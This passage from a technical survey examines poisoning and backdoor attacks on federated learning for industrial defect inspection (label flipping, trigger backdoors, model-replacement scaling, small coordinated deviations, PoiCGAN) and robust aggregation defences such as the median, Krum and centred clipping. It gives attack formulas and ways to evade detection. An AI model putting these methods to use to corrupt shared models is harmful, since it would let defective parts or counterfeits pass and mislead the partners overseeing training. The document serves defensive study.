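The damage mostly lasts only as long as the poisoning. When the malicious clients stopped after round 75, the model recovered. When they continued, the final model recognised 58 per cent of the dogs if at least one of the five clients in the last round was malicious, and 73 per cent if none was. A malicious factory would normally still be taking part at the end of training.

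Some later attacks change the images instead. P V and colleagues describe clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters images imperceptibly but keeps the correct labels, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. They consider this attack unfeasible when clients' data differ, as they usually do between factories. Other methods use generative networks to produce realistic poisoned images. Nearly all the poisoning attacks in the survey's tables were tested on public datasets, such as digits and everyday photographs, though Liu and colleagues designed a targeted attack, PoiCGAN, for industrial images.

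### Backdoors

A backdoor makes the model err only when a picture contains a trigger, a feature that the attacker chooses. In one test, Baruch and colleagues used a bright five-by-five-pixel square in the corner of the picture. An attacker who relies on such a pattern must also edit the pictures that the finished model will classify. Bagdasaryan and colleagues avoided this by using features of the scene itself, teaching a model to label cars as birds if the cars were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. In a factory, the trigger could be a stamp that one supplier puts on its parts. The model would pass damaged parts with that stamp and classify all other parts normally.

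The attacker trains on a mixture of ordinary pictures and trigger pictures, so the network learns the false rule along with the real task. If the attacker sends the resulting update unaltered, the honest updates dilute it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with the server drawing ten at random each round, and found that an unaltered update from one poisoned client in one round had no lasting effect. Over 100 rounds, an attacker who poisoned only data had to control 20 per cent of the clients to match one who controlled 1 per cent and also enlarged the updates. One factory in a federation of five makes up 20 per cent of the clients, so poisoning the data alone may be enough there.

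Honest training gradually erases a backdoor. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect this is because green cars look more like the honest clients' pictures, so honest training overwrites the false rule. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may vanish over the rounds. However, a malicious factory, unlike a phone, can renew its backdoor in every round until the partners exclude it.

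Chen and colleagues retested six backdoor attacks on 100 clients that differed in their data, computing power and connections. Between 1 and 10 per cent of the clients were malicious, and the server drew ten clients at random each round and combined their updates with plain FedAvg. Several attacks achieved high success rates on CIFAR-10 and on text, but most did poorly on one tabular dataset. Success rates were often unstable, and a larger share of malicious clients did not always raise them. Random selection, which factories normally do not use, was one reason for the weaker results.

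### Scaled updates

An attacker who can edit its update does not have to accept dilution. Let p be its weight in the average, Δ its update, and R the combined contribution of all other clients. For one parameter, the server computes w(new) = w + p·Δ + R. An attacker who wants the new value to be x solves for its own update:

Δ = (x − w − R)/p

This equation has a solution for every x as long as p is above zero, so one client can set the result of an average that accepts updates of any size. A client with a smaller weight just has to send a larger update. In the three-factory example, w is 0.50, C's weight is 0.1 and the others contribute 0.03, so C must send +3.7 to make the new value 0.90. C does not know the 0.03 in advance, but if it ignores the others and sends +4.0, the result is 0.93, which is close enough for most purposes. The same calculation applies to every parameter, so C can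 replace the whole network with one it has trained to contain a backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. It works best late in training, when the honest updates largely cancel out and R is close to zero. In their experiment, one malicious client took part in one round and multiplied its update by 100. The success rate on trigger images jumped to almost 100 per cent and then declined gradually, while main-task accuracy did not fall.

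The required scaling factor is 1/p, where p is the client's share of the training images. It is 10 for one of ten equal factories and 2 for a factory that holds half of all the images. When clients have equal shares, the factor grows with their number, so scaling is easier to hide in a small federation than in a large one.

Attackers can also use scaling in an untargeted attack. In inner product manipulation, the malicious clients send the average of the honest updates, reversed and multiplied by a factor ε. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) shows that with f malicious clients among n, the server's average points opposite to the honest average once ε exceeds (n − f)/f. With five factories, ε must exceed 4 if one is malicious and 1.5 if two are.

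A client that simply scales up its update leaves signs that a server can detect. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) simulated ten clients that all took part in every round, which is close to a factory federation. One client multiplied its update by ten to make the shared model classify a single picture of a sandal as a sneaker. After three rounds the model gave the wrong answer with high confidence, and it still learned the rest of the task well. A server could have caught the client in every round with two checks. A model built from its update alone did much worse on validation images than the shared model, and the distances between its update and the others followed a different pattern from those of honest clients. The values in its update covered a smaller range than those in honest updates, probably because the client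 had trained on one picture, so a limit on size alone might have missed it.

Bhagoji and colleagues then had the client train for the false answer and for normal-looking results on both checks at once, and it escaped detection in almost all rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did much the same by adding a penalty for anything the server's detector would flag as unusual. They also note that a client can enlarge its update right up to the server's limit. The backdoor is then weaker than after a full replacement but can still work.

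Recent papers describe scaling as less of a threat than these experiments suggest. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic, because the attacker needs more control over the client. Chen and colleagues found that scaling can noticeably lower main-task accuracy and argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden should avoid it.

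### Small deviations that add up

An attacker who controls several clients can harm the shared model without sending any unusual updates. Suppose that six honest factories return +0.04, +0.07, +0.09, +0.11, +0.13 and +0.16 for one parameter, an average of 0.10. Three malicious clients each send +0.05, which is within the honest range, but the average of all nine falls to 0.083. The median, which some robust rules use to resist bad updates, falls further, from 0.10 to 0.07. With only one malicious client, the average would be 0.093 and the median 0.09.

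Baruch and colleagues turned this into an attack. The attacker uses the clients it controls to estimate the average and standard deviation (spread) of the honest values, then shifts every parameter by a fixed number of standard deviations. Because the malicious values all shift the same way, they add up as systematic faults do. To see how much harm a shift of this size can do, the researchers first applied it to all the machines.

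| Shift in every parameter | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 standard deviation | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 77.8% | 17.5% |

The attack did more damage on CIFAR-10 because it is the harder task, and the updates from honest clients therefore have a larger standard deviation. The same probably holds for steel defects that look alike.

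In the attack on CIFAR-10, a fifth of the 51 machines shifted their values by one standard deviation. With plain averaging, the model lost 28 per cent of its normal accuracy. It lost more with three rules designed to resist bad updates, at 45 per cent with trimmed mean, 52 per cent with Bulyan and 66 per cent with Krum. Plain averaging did best because it spread the shift over all the machines, but it is still vulnerable to scaled updates.

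An attacker can also plant a backdoor with small deviations. With a limit of 0.2 standard deviations and 24 per cent of the machines malicious, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 81 to 95 per cent under the three robust rules and 7 per cent under plain averaging. On digits, the attack also succeeded under plain averaging when the attacker used a limit of one standard deviation and put more weight on the backdoor. Its success rate reached 100 per cent, while main-task accuracy was still 95.6 per cent.

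These machines each held a random share of one dataset. Updates from factories that make different products vary more, which makes a malicious update harder to detect. However, a single factory cannot easily use its own unusual images to estimate how much its partners' updates vary, and the attack is much weaker with only one client.

Fang and colleagues tailored their attack to the server's rule for combining clients' updates. The attacker works out which way the shared model would move without an attack, then chooses updates that push it as far as possible in the opposite direction. On handwritten digits, this raised the error rate under Krum from 11 to 75 per cent. Flipping labels did far less damage against the same kinds of rule.

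The Min-Max attack sets the size of the deviation by a simple condition. As Yue and colleagues describe it, the attacker adds a harmful change to the average honest update and makes it as large as possible, provided that no honest update is farther from the malicious one than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

largest distance (malicious, honest) ≤ largest distance (honest, honest)

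As a rough calculation, suppose that each honest update is a distance r from their average and that these differences are unrelated, as they tend to be with millions of parameters. Two honest updates are then about 1.41r apart, so a malicious update can move r from the average in a harmful direction and still meet the condition. That is no farther than any honest update, but all the malicious clients can move in the same direction. One honest plant with an unusual product lets them move even farther.

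*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) introduced the Min-Max attack and reported that its attacks reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier ones. Min-Max needs the honest clients' updates or a good estimate of them. *PoisonedFL* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) attributes the weakness of earlier attacks against defences to malicious clients coordinating only within each round, so their updates can cancel out if the direction changes between rounds. The PoisonedFL attack keeps the malicious updates consistent over many rounds, which is easy for a factory that takes part in all of them.

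### More damage or less notice

An attacker who wants more effect must usually accept more risk of detection. An untargeted attack visibly lowers accuracy, and the server can respond by leaving out groups of clients and observing what changes. A targeted attack barely lowers overall accuracy, so a server that tracks only that figure can miss it. Attackers can also combine types of attack. For example, an attacker whose goal is a backdoor can poison data, scale an update or make many small deviations.

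| Attack | What the attacker must control | What it harms | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Labels at a sizeable share of clients, or at one that holds most pictures of a class | Mainly the relabelled class | Unusual changes in the parameters for that class; poor results for it on correctly labelled images |
| Backdoor | Images and labels at one or more clients, and often the update | Only pictures with the trigger | Usually none on ordinary test images |
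| Scaled update | The update of a single client | Anything, up to the whole model | A large or oddly shaped update; that client's own model may do badly on test images |
| Small deviations | Updates of several clients, and an estimate of the honest spread | All classes, or only pictures with a trigger | No outlier, but malicious updates may be unusually alike |

Yue and colleagues warn that attackers may also split into groups. Some could send decoys to mislead the server while others carry out the real attack, and all of them could switch methods between rounds. None of the existing defences they examined was safe in all these cases, but they assumed a worst case in which the attackers can see all clients' data. Splitting up requires several malicious clients, so with five factories the most plausible route is a supplier with access to more than one.

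## How well have attacks worked on industrial images?

Few researchers have tested attacks on industrial images, and fewer still have done so in federated learning. The most extensive test is PoiCGAN, in which Liu and colleagues attacked classifiers of steel defects, power-line faults and textures. They made the shared model mislabel about 84 per cent of the pictures they targeted, but only by confusing one defect type or texture with another. Two other groups got classifiers to accept faulty items as sound, which is usually the costlier error in inspection, but they trained those classifiers centrally. There appear to be no published poisoning tests on wafer maps, circuit boards or castings.

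### Generated pictures with the wrong label

In PoiCGAN, the attacker tries to make the shared model label pictures of a source class, such as scratches, as a target class, such as crazing. PoiCGAN trains the malicious clients on artificial pictures that look like scratches but carry the label "crazing", whereas label flipping relabels real pictures.

A conditional generative adversarial network, or CGAN, makes these pictures. It consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers and a label into a picture. The discriminator takes a picture and a label and returns a value D between 0 and 1, which is high if the picture looks real and fits the label. The attacker trains the discriminator on three kinds of input:

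- real scratches labelled "crazing", for which D should be high;
- real pictures of all other classes with their correct labels, for which D should also be high;
- generated pictures labelled "crazing", for which D should be low.

The discriminator's training minimises the following sum, averaged over many pictures:

−log D(scratch, "crazing") − log D(other picture, its own label) − log(1 − D(generated picture, "crazing"))

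The generator is trained to raise D for its own pictures. Because the discriminator accepts scratches as crazing, the generator learns to produce scratches when given the label "crazing". The paper's formula for the generator has the opposite sign, which would reward pictures that look fake. This is probably a misprint, since the generated pictures grew more realistic during training.

The attacker needs only a few real pictures, but has to stop training the generator at the right point. After too few rounds, the generated pictures are too crude to teach the model anything about scratches. After too many, they are almost copies of real scratches, so the attack becomes label flipping and conflicts with the correctly labelled scratches at honest clients. On the Kylberg textures, 200 rounds of generator training gave an attack success rate of 80 per cent, with main-task accuracy close to 90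 per cent.

### Results with and without defences

Liu and colleagues made eight of their 20 simulated clients malicious, and these clients trained only on generated images from round 50 of 200. The server used FedAvg. With ten clients drawn at random each round, malicious clients would have supplied at least half of the updates in about a third of the rounds.

PoiCGAN's attack success rate averaged 83.97 per cent over the three image sets. Three older attacks averaged between 53 and 68 per cent, 15.57 to 30.8 points lower. They were Tolpegin and colleagues' label flipping, Bhagoji and colleagues' disguised updates, and a distance-aware attack that looks for the target class easiest to reach from the source class. The abstract of the PoiCGAN paper wrongly gives 83.97 per cent as the margin over the older attacks, but the results section gives the correct margin. Main-task accuracy under PoiCGAN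 averaged 85.13 per cent, 8.87 points below the average without an attack. The older attacks lowered it by more than 20 points.

The researchers then added a defence to each image set. FLAME groups similar updates and adds noise, RLR adjusts the learning rate when updates look abnormal, and Krum keeps the update closest to its neighbours.

| Defence and image set | Measure | Label flipping | Disguised updates | Distance-aware | PoiCGAN |
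|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, InsPLAD-fault | Attack success | 8.7% | 13.0% | 8.7% | 56.5% |
| | Accuracy (88.4% unattacked) | 88.6% | 87.8% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| RLR, NEU-CLS | Attack success | 25.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| | Accuracy (94.4% unattacked) | 88.0% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 77.3% |
| Krum, Kylberg | Attack success | 15.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| | Accuracy (99.2% unattacked) | 86.9% | 91.8% | 86.3% | 87.8% |

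PoiCGAN outperformed the older attacks in all three tests. The table does not show which defence works best, because each was tested on a different image set and a different network. It also omits the error rate of an unattacked model, so a success rate of 8.7 per cent may only reflect the model's ordinary confusion between two classes.

### Twenty pictures per test

The success rates are based on very few images. The InsPLAD-fault rates are consistent with a source class of 23 test images, of which PoiCGAN caused 13 to be misclassified and the weakest attacks two. The only group of 23 in that test set shows rust on one of three types of component, so the researchers seem to have attacked that group rather than the whole rust class. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 13 out of 23 is about 37 to 74 per cent. It accounts only for the choice of test images, and results could also vary between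 training runs.

The Kylberg figures are consistent with 20 test pictures per class. That is the number you get by dividing 560 test pictures among 28 textures, although the paper lists only six classes for this set. On NEU-CLS, the stated split leaves 90 test pictures per defect type, but success rates of 25 and 55 per cent are impossible with 90 pictures and possible with 20. If 20 is right, PoiCGAN succeeded on 14 steel-defect pictures and the distance-aware attack on 11, a difference that could easily be chance. PoiCGAN's lead over all three older attacks on the other two image sets is too large to be chance.

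The accuracy figures have a similar problem. No whole number of correct pictures out of the full 146 in the test set gives any of the accuracies for InsPLAD-fault under FLAME, but all of them are possible with 123, the number left after removing the 23 attacked pictures. Apparently the researchers left out the attacked pictures when they measured accuracy under attack but included them when they measured the unattacked model. Under PoiCGAN, the model classified 106 of the 123 correctly. It can have classified at most ten of the 23 attacked pictures correctly, which makes at most 116 of 146, or 79.5 per cent. The fall from 88.4 per cent would then be at least 8.9 points instead of 2.2. If the researchers counted the same way in the tests without defences, the average fall of 8.87 points is also too small.

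With the RLR defence, accuracy on steel defects fell by 17.1 points. Misclassifying every image from one of the six classes would lower accuracy by at most 16.7 points, so the attack or the defence also damaged other classes. Partners who tested the model on a balanced set of steel defects would notice a loss of that size.

Liu and colleagues also claim that the malicious models are hard to tell from honest ones. They compressed each model's parameters into two numbers and measured the distance between the average malicious model and the average honest one. On InsPLAD-fault, this distance was about one sixth as large for PoiCGAN as for the older attacks. However, two numbers retain little of a network with 11.2 million parameters, and a server can also test each model's accuracy. A model trained by a client only on pictures labelled "crazing" would probably do badly on a few correctly labelled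 pictures of other defects, because its training never rewards any other answer. None of the three defences makes that check.

The attack also needed a large share of the clients to be malicious. Liu and colleagues found that attack success on InsPLAD-fault rose with this share, and they chose 40 per cent as the best balance between success and accuracy, which would be eight companies in a federation of 20.

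### Why overall accuracy hides a missed defect

Every class in these tests is a type of defect or a texture. If the model labels a scratch as crazing, an engineer may check the wrong machine, but the inspection system still rejects the part. Passing a defective part as good is worse for a factory, and overall accuracy measures this error poorly because defective parts are rare.

Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts, of which 200 are defective, and 50 of those are cracked. A model that passes every part is right 98 per cent of the time. The table compares this model with three others.

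| Model | Defective parts caught | Good parts rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 180 of 200 | 98 | 98.8% |
| The same model after an attack that makes it pass all cracks | 135 of 200 | 98 | 98.4% |
| Model that passes every part | 0 of 200 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Cautious model | 200 of 200 | 294 | 97.1% |

The attack lets through 45 more cracked parts but lowers accuracy by less than half a point, which partners could attribute to ordinary variation between rounds. The cautious model finds every defect but has the lowest accuracy of the four. The partners would need to measure the share of defective parts caught, separately for each defect type, and the share of good parts rejected. Even these measurements are uncertain for a rare defect, since a plant with ten crack images in its test set cannot reliably tell a model that catches 90 per cent of cracks from one that catches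 70 per cent.

*Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) reports the same effect, though not on images known to be industrial. Randomly mislabelling 900 of 2,500 images at two clients lowered the shared model's accuracy by 1.4 points, while relabelling one specific class as another lowered it by only 0.06 points. The researchers still judged the second attack strong enough because the damage was visible in the confusion matrix, a table that shows how many images of each true class the model assigned to each label.

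### Counterfeit chips and printed parts

One other federated test on industrial photographs concerns counterfeit computer chips, where the error that matters is accepting a fake as genuine. Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues (2026, *FedEDAuth*) started with photographs of 6,387 chips and turned 3,000 of them into simulated counterfeits by adding scratches, smudges, fingerprints and fading. They divided the pictures unevenly among 50 clients, five of which were malicious and held 4.46 per cent of the training data. The malicious clients added faint scratches to all their pictures, genuine and counterfeit, and kept the correct labels.

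Scratches are one sign of the simulated counterfeits, so training on scratched pictures of genuine chips teaches the model to ignore scratches. An honest client with a scratched lens would produce much the same data.

| Rule for combining updates | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 94.47% | 93.01% | 1.46 points |
| Trimmed mean | 93.33% | 92.18% | 1.15 points |
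| Krum | 83.42% | 78.73% | 4.69 points |

The test set, 15 per cent of the data, has about 958 images, so the attack added about 14 errors under FedAvg and 11 under trimmed mean. Training the same model twice can produce differences of that size, and Lodge and colleagues leave repeated runs with different random starts to future work. Krum lowered accuracy by 11 points without any attack, far more than the attack did under any of the rules.

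The stated aim of the attack is to pass counterfeits as genuine, but the results for the attacked models include only overall accuracy. The 14 extra errors could all be counterfeits that the model accepted, or all genuine chips that it rejected. Nearly half the pictures are counterfeits, so overall accuracy is a better guide to missed counterfeits here than it would be on a production line, where counterfeits would be rarer. Even if the model accepted 14 more counterfeits, that would be only about 3 per cent of the 450 or so counterfeits in the test set.

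A test on metal 3D printing found far more damage from one factory's false labels, but it used sensor readings instead of pictures. Ahmmed, Isanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Defect Detection in Additive Manufacturing*, divided data from a laser printer for titanium parts among five simulated factories. A linear classifier used six measurements, including the size and temperature of the melted spot, to sort the printing into three classes: normal, missing laser beam and missing powder. At the factory with the weakest local model, the researchers changed 90 per cent of the "normal" labels to "no powder". The shared model's accuracy fell to 35.07 per cent, about the same as random guessing.

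This attack causes false alarms because it teaches the model to call normal printing faulty. Ahmmed and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.05 per cent and a weighted F1 score of 0.80 after a defence removed the bad factory. Those two numbers cannot both be right for the same test, because an accuracy of 98 per cent implies a weighted F1 of at least 0.96.

### Cracks and layout faults that pass as sound

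The clearest industrial example of a defect that is classified as sound comes from laser welding. In *An illumination based backdoor attack against crack detection systems*, Huo, Schmies and colleagues (2025) filmed welds on stainless steel sheets one millimetre thick while pulling on every sheet, which cracked the weld if the pull was strong or fast enough. They trained a small network on one computer, without federation, to classify each video frame as cracked or not cracked.

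The trigger was a spot of light, which would not look out of place in a welding shop. The researchers drew it into the frames with software, making it brightest at the centre and fading it evenly toward the edge. They assumed an attacker who can change the training images but does not know the network or control its training, much like an employee with access to one plant's archive. They tried two versions of the attack:

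- With wrong labels, they added the spot to one video of a cracking weld and labelled its crack frames as sound. This changed about 2 per cent of all training frames.
- With correct labels, they added the spot only to crack-free frames and altered the contrast, so that the network would rely more on the light. This required changing about 40 per cent of the training frames.

| Model | Accuracy on normal frames | Crack frames missed when the spot is present |
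|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.26% | not reported |
| Wrong labels, 2% of frames | 98.83% | 98.86% |
| Correct labels, 40% of frames | 99.23% | 94.86% |

The poisoned models appeared to work correctly on normal frames. The effect of the light spot depended on its position. When it was in the corners of the picture instead of the centre, the models missed between 46 and 86 per cent of the crack frames.

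The percentages also overstate how often a cracked weld would go undetected. They are consistent with a test set of 175 crack frames, and a single cracking weld yields about 200, so the result may come from one weld. In the example Huo and colleagues plot, the attacked models still raised an alarm, 122 and 132 frames later than on the normal video. At 778 frames a second and a welding speed of one metre a minute, the delay is about 0.16 seconds, or less than 3 millimetres of weld. If one alarm is enough to reject a part, the system would still have rejected this one. The delay matters more if the system must correct the welding process as soon as a crack starts.

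An attacker can also hide faults in a chip's design. A lithographic hotspot is a place in a chip's layout that obeys the design rules but is likely to print badly. In *Bias Busters*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020) considered a dishonest designer who supplies some of the layouts used to train a network to find hotspots. The designer adds a small, harmless-looking metal shape to hotspot-free layouts, and the network learns to classify layouts containing the shape as hotspot-free. The designer can then hide a real hotspot by placing the shape next to it. With less than 4 per cent of the training layouts poisoned, the attack hid 84 per cent of the hotspots. All the labels were correct, so checking them would not have exposed the designer.

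Liu, Tan and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate to about zero without knowing the shape used in the attack or who had poisoned the data. They made many slightly altered copies of every training layout, shifting edges by a few nanometres. Some copies of the poisoned layouts became hotspots that still contained the shape, so the network learned that the shape doesn't indicate whether a layout is a hotspot.

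A federation of factories could not easily copy this defence. The server has no access to the poisoned pictures, and a malicious plant would not make altered copies of its own pictures. Simulation can determine whether an altered layout is a hotspot, but an inspector may need to label an altered photograph of a weld.

Because defects are scarce, many inspection systems learn what good parts look like and flag anything too different, rather than sorting defects into classes. One such method, DeepSAD, converts each picture into a list of features and labels it abnormal if its squared distance from the centre of the normal pictures exceeds a threshold. In *BadSAD*, Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024) put white squares in the corners of some normal training pictures and changed the training objective so that abnormal pictures stayed fairly near the normal ones. Adding the squares to an abnormal picture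 could then bring its distance below the threshold. They believed this was the first backdoor attack on image anomaly detectors.

The attacker in this case controls all of the training, whereas a malicious factory controls only its own share, so averaging with honest updates would probably weaken the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues also tested only handwritten digits, clothing and everyday photographs, treating one class in each set as normal. A sneaker among shirts is much easier to recognise as abnormal than a hairline crack in a casting, so the attack might need a smaller change to make a cracked part pass as normal.

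## How can a server limit the harm of a few bad updates?

One client can set an average to any value by scaling its update. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that the same holds for any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, so changing the weights does not help. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that bounds the influence of a minority of bad updates. The proofs for such rules assume the worst case, in which bad clients are Byzantine: they may send anything and may know what the honest clients are sending.

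Suppose five factories with equal weights send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 and −20 for one parameter. The first four are honest and average 1.075. The average of all five is −3.14, so the shared parameter moves in the wrong direction by about three times the correct distance.

### Sorting each parameter: median and trimmed mean

With the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter and takes the middle one. The sorted values are −20, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, so the result is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the fifth factory had sent −20 million. As long as fewer than half the clients are bad, the median cannot lie outside the range of the honest clients' values.

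The trimmed mean removes a share β of the values at each end and averages the rest. With β = 0.2, the server drops −20 and 1.3 and averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which again gives 1.0. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires the server to guess the share of bad clients, because β must be at least that high.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, tested the median and the trimmed mean on handwritten digits. They divided 60,000 pictures at random among 40 machines and mislabelled everything on two of them, turning 0 into 9, 1 into 8 and so on. With plain averaging, the accuracy of a simple linear classifier fell from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent. It was 87.2 per cent with the median and 86.9 per cent with the trimmed mean. The two bad machines sent updates of ordinary size, so a check for enormous values would have missed them.

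### Comparing whole updates: Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median

A server can also judge each update as a whole by its distance from the others. However, two bad clients working together can defeat a server that simply picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to the rest. One sends an extreme update, which drags the average of all the updates far from the honest ones. The other sends that average, which the server picks because the average always has the smallest total squared distance.

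Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, avoids this by ignoring updates that are far from the others. The server scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of bad clients to tolerate. It then uses only the update with the lowest score. With five clients and f = 1, each score is based on the two nearest neighbours.

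| Update | Two nearest values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| −20 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 436.81 + 441 = 877.81 |

Krum picks 1.0, but later papers do not all count neighbours in the same way. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) uses one more neighbour. With three neighbours, 1.1 has the lowest score, 0.09, so Krum picks it instead. In a small federation, this difference in counting can change which client's update the server uses.

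Krum uses one update and discards the rest, which wastes most of the clients' work. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it drops only −20 and returns 1.075, the average of the honest updates. Bareilles and colleagues cite several studies in which Multi-Krum was more robust than Krum and trained models faster.

Krum has a weakness in models with many parameters. According to *Cronus* (2019), an attacker who knows the honest updates can exploit it by sending their average with one parameter set to a very large value. Suppose honest values vary by about 0.01 in each of ResNet-18's 11.2 million parameters. Two honest updates are then about 47 apart in Euclidean distance, but each is only about 33 from the honest average. The attacker can therefore shift one parameter by up to about 33, or 3,300 times the normal variation, and still get a better score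 than an honest client.

Bulyan, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed in 2018, closes this gap in two steps. The server first applies Krum repeatedly to build a shortlist of updates. Then, for each parameter, it takes the median of the shortlist and averages the values closest to it, which excludes an extreme value even if it appears in only one parameter. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f bad ones, so five factories cannot use it, since even one bad client requires seven. With seven clients and one bad, the counts in *FedGraM* (2025) give a shortlist of five updates and an average of three values per parameter. The counts in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) give a shortlist of three and leave only one value.

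The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the updates, where each distance counts in proportion to the client's weight:

minimise α₁·‖z − Δ₁‖ + α₂·‖z − Δ₂‖ + … + αₙ·‖z − Δₙ‖

Because the distances are not squared, each update pulls on the result with the same force at any distance. With one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the example again gives 1.0.

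*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) replaces the weighted average with this rule. The rule withstands bad clients with up to half the total weight. If they hold a fifth of the weight, the result is at most 2.7 times as far from the honest average as the farthest honest update is, and if they hold two fifths, at most six times. However, the weights usually come from the image counts that clients report, so a factory that claims more than half of all the images controls the result. The method needs three times the traffic of FedAvg when the server can see only sums of updates, but a server that sees each update can do the calculation itself.

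For a factory federation, the server's computing time hardly matters. The median's computing time grows in proportion to the number of clients, and Krum's grows with the square of that number. With 20 clients and ResNet-18, Krum compares 190 pairs of updates, which requires about two billion subtractions and takes seconds.

### Limiting size and checking direction

Norm bounding keeps the average but limits the length of each update. If an update is longer than a limit M, the server scales it down to M:

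Δ → Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

With M = 1.5, the server turns −20 into −1.5 and leaves the honest values alone, so the average is 0.56. This has the right sign but is only half the honest average, because the bad client still contributes as much as the limit allows. To set M, the server needs to know the usual size of honest updates. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) reports update lengths of about 6 in one task and tries limits of 6, 4 and 2. The server can also add random noise to the result to blur small manipulations.

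Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, limit the distance from a reference point instead of the length. In their centred clipping, the reference v is normally the result of the previous round, and τ is the largest distance allowed:

v(new) = v + average of (Δ − v) · min(1, τ/‖Δ − v‖)

Suppose the previous result was 1.0 and τ is 0.5. The honest clients' updates differ from that result by 0, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.3, and the server cuts the bad client's difference from −21 to −0.5. The average of the five differences is −0.04, so the new result is 0.96. The bad client can move the result by at most 0.1 in one step, whatever it sends. If the previous result is a poor reference, the server can repeat the calculation. Starting from 0 instead of 1.0, one step gives 0.3, and further steps approach 0.95.

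The robust learning rate (RLR) of Ozdayi and colleagues uses the direction of client updates. For each parameter, the server counts how many clients' updates would raise it and how many would lower it. If the difference is smaller than a threshold θ, the server reverses the averaged step for that parameter. The idea is that an attacker planting a backdoor pushes some parameters in a direction that the honest clients do not share. Suppose four honest clients send +0.1, −0.1, +0.05 and −0.05, and a malicious one sends +1. The honest updates cancel out, so the average of 0.2 comes entirely from the malicious client. Three updates are positive and two are negative, a difference of 1, so with θ = 3 the server moves the parameter by −0.2.

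RLR does not limit the size of updates, so it is unsafe on its own against the update of −20. The vote is four to one, a difference of 3, so with θ = 3 the server accepts the average of −3.14. With θ = 4, the server reverses the average to +3.14, which is the right direction but three times too far. Ozdayi and colleagues point out that RLR can be combined with norm bounding. In the example, combining them with M = 1.5 and θ = 3 gives 0.56.

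### A bad value that looks honest

If the fifth factory sends 0.95 instead of −20, every rule accepts the value because it lies within the honest factories' range of 0.9 to 1.3.

| Rule | Fifth client sends −20 | Fifth client sends 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −3.14 | 1.05 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean (one dropped at each end) | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Krum (f = 1) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Multi-Krum (m = 4) | 1.08 | 0.99 |
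| Geometric median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Norm bounding (M = 1.5) | 0.56 | 1.05 |
| Centred clipping (from 1.0, τ = 0.5) | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| RLR (θ = 3) with norm bounding | 0.56 | 1.05 |

All the results in the last column are below the honest average of 1.075. The plain average is among the closest to it, as it was in the small-deviation experiment by Baruch and colleagues. Krum does worst because the bad client's value, 0.95, sits between two honest values and so gets the lowest score. The server then uses that update alone. Multi-Krum keeps 0.95 and drops the honest 1.3.

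No rule that uses only these five numbers could do better, because an honest factory might also have sent 0.95. One such update does little harm, but a client that sends a slightly low value in every round is dangerous.

### Using earlier rounds

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that such small shifts defeat any rule that treats each round separately. Even on an easy problem with a single best solution, the model stays a certain distance from that solution however many rounds it trains. The distance grows with the share of bad clients and with the random noise in honest updates, which hides the shifts. The theorem covers the median, trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and geometric median.

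The remedy is worker momentum. Each client sends a running average of its updates instead of the latest one:

momentum(new) = β · momentum(old) + (1 − β) · latest update

A running average reduces random noise but preserves a consistent shift. Suppose honest updates vary by 0.2 around their common value and a bad client shifts its own by 0.2, which is too little to notice. With β = 0.9, the honest variation falls to about 0.05 after enough rounds, while the shift remains 0.2. The shift is then more than four times the normal variation, so a robust rule can limit it.

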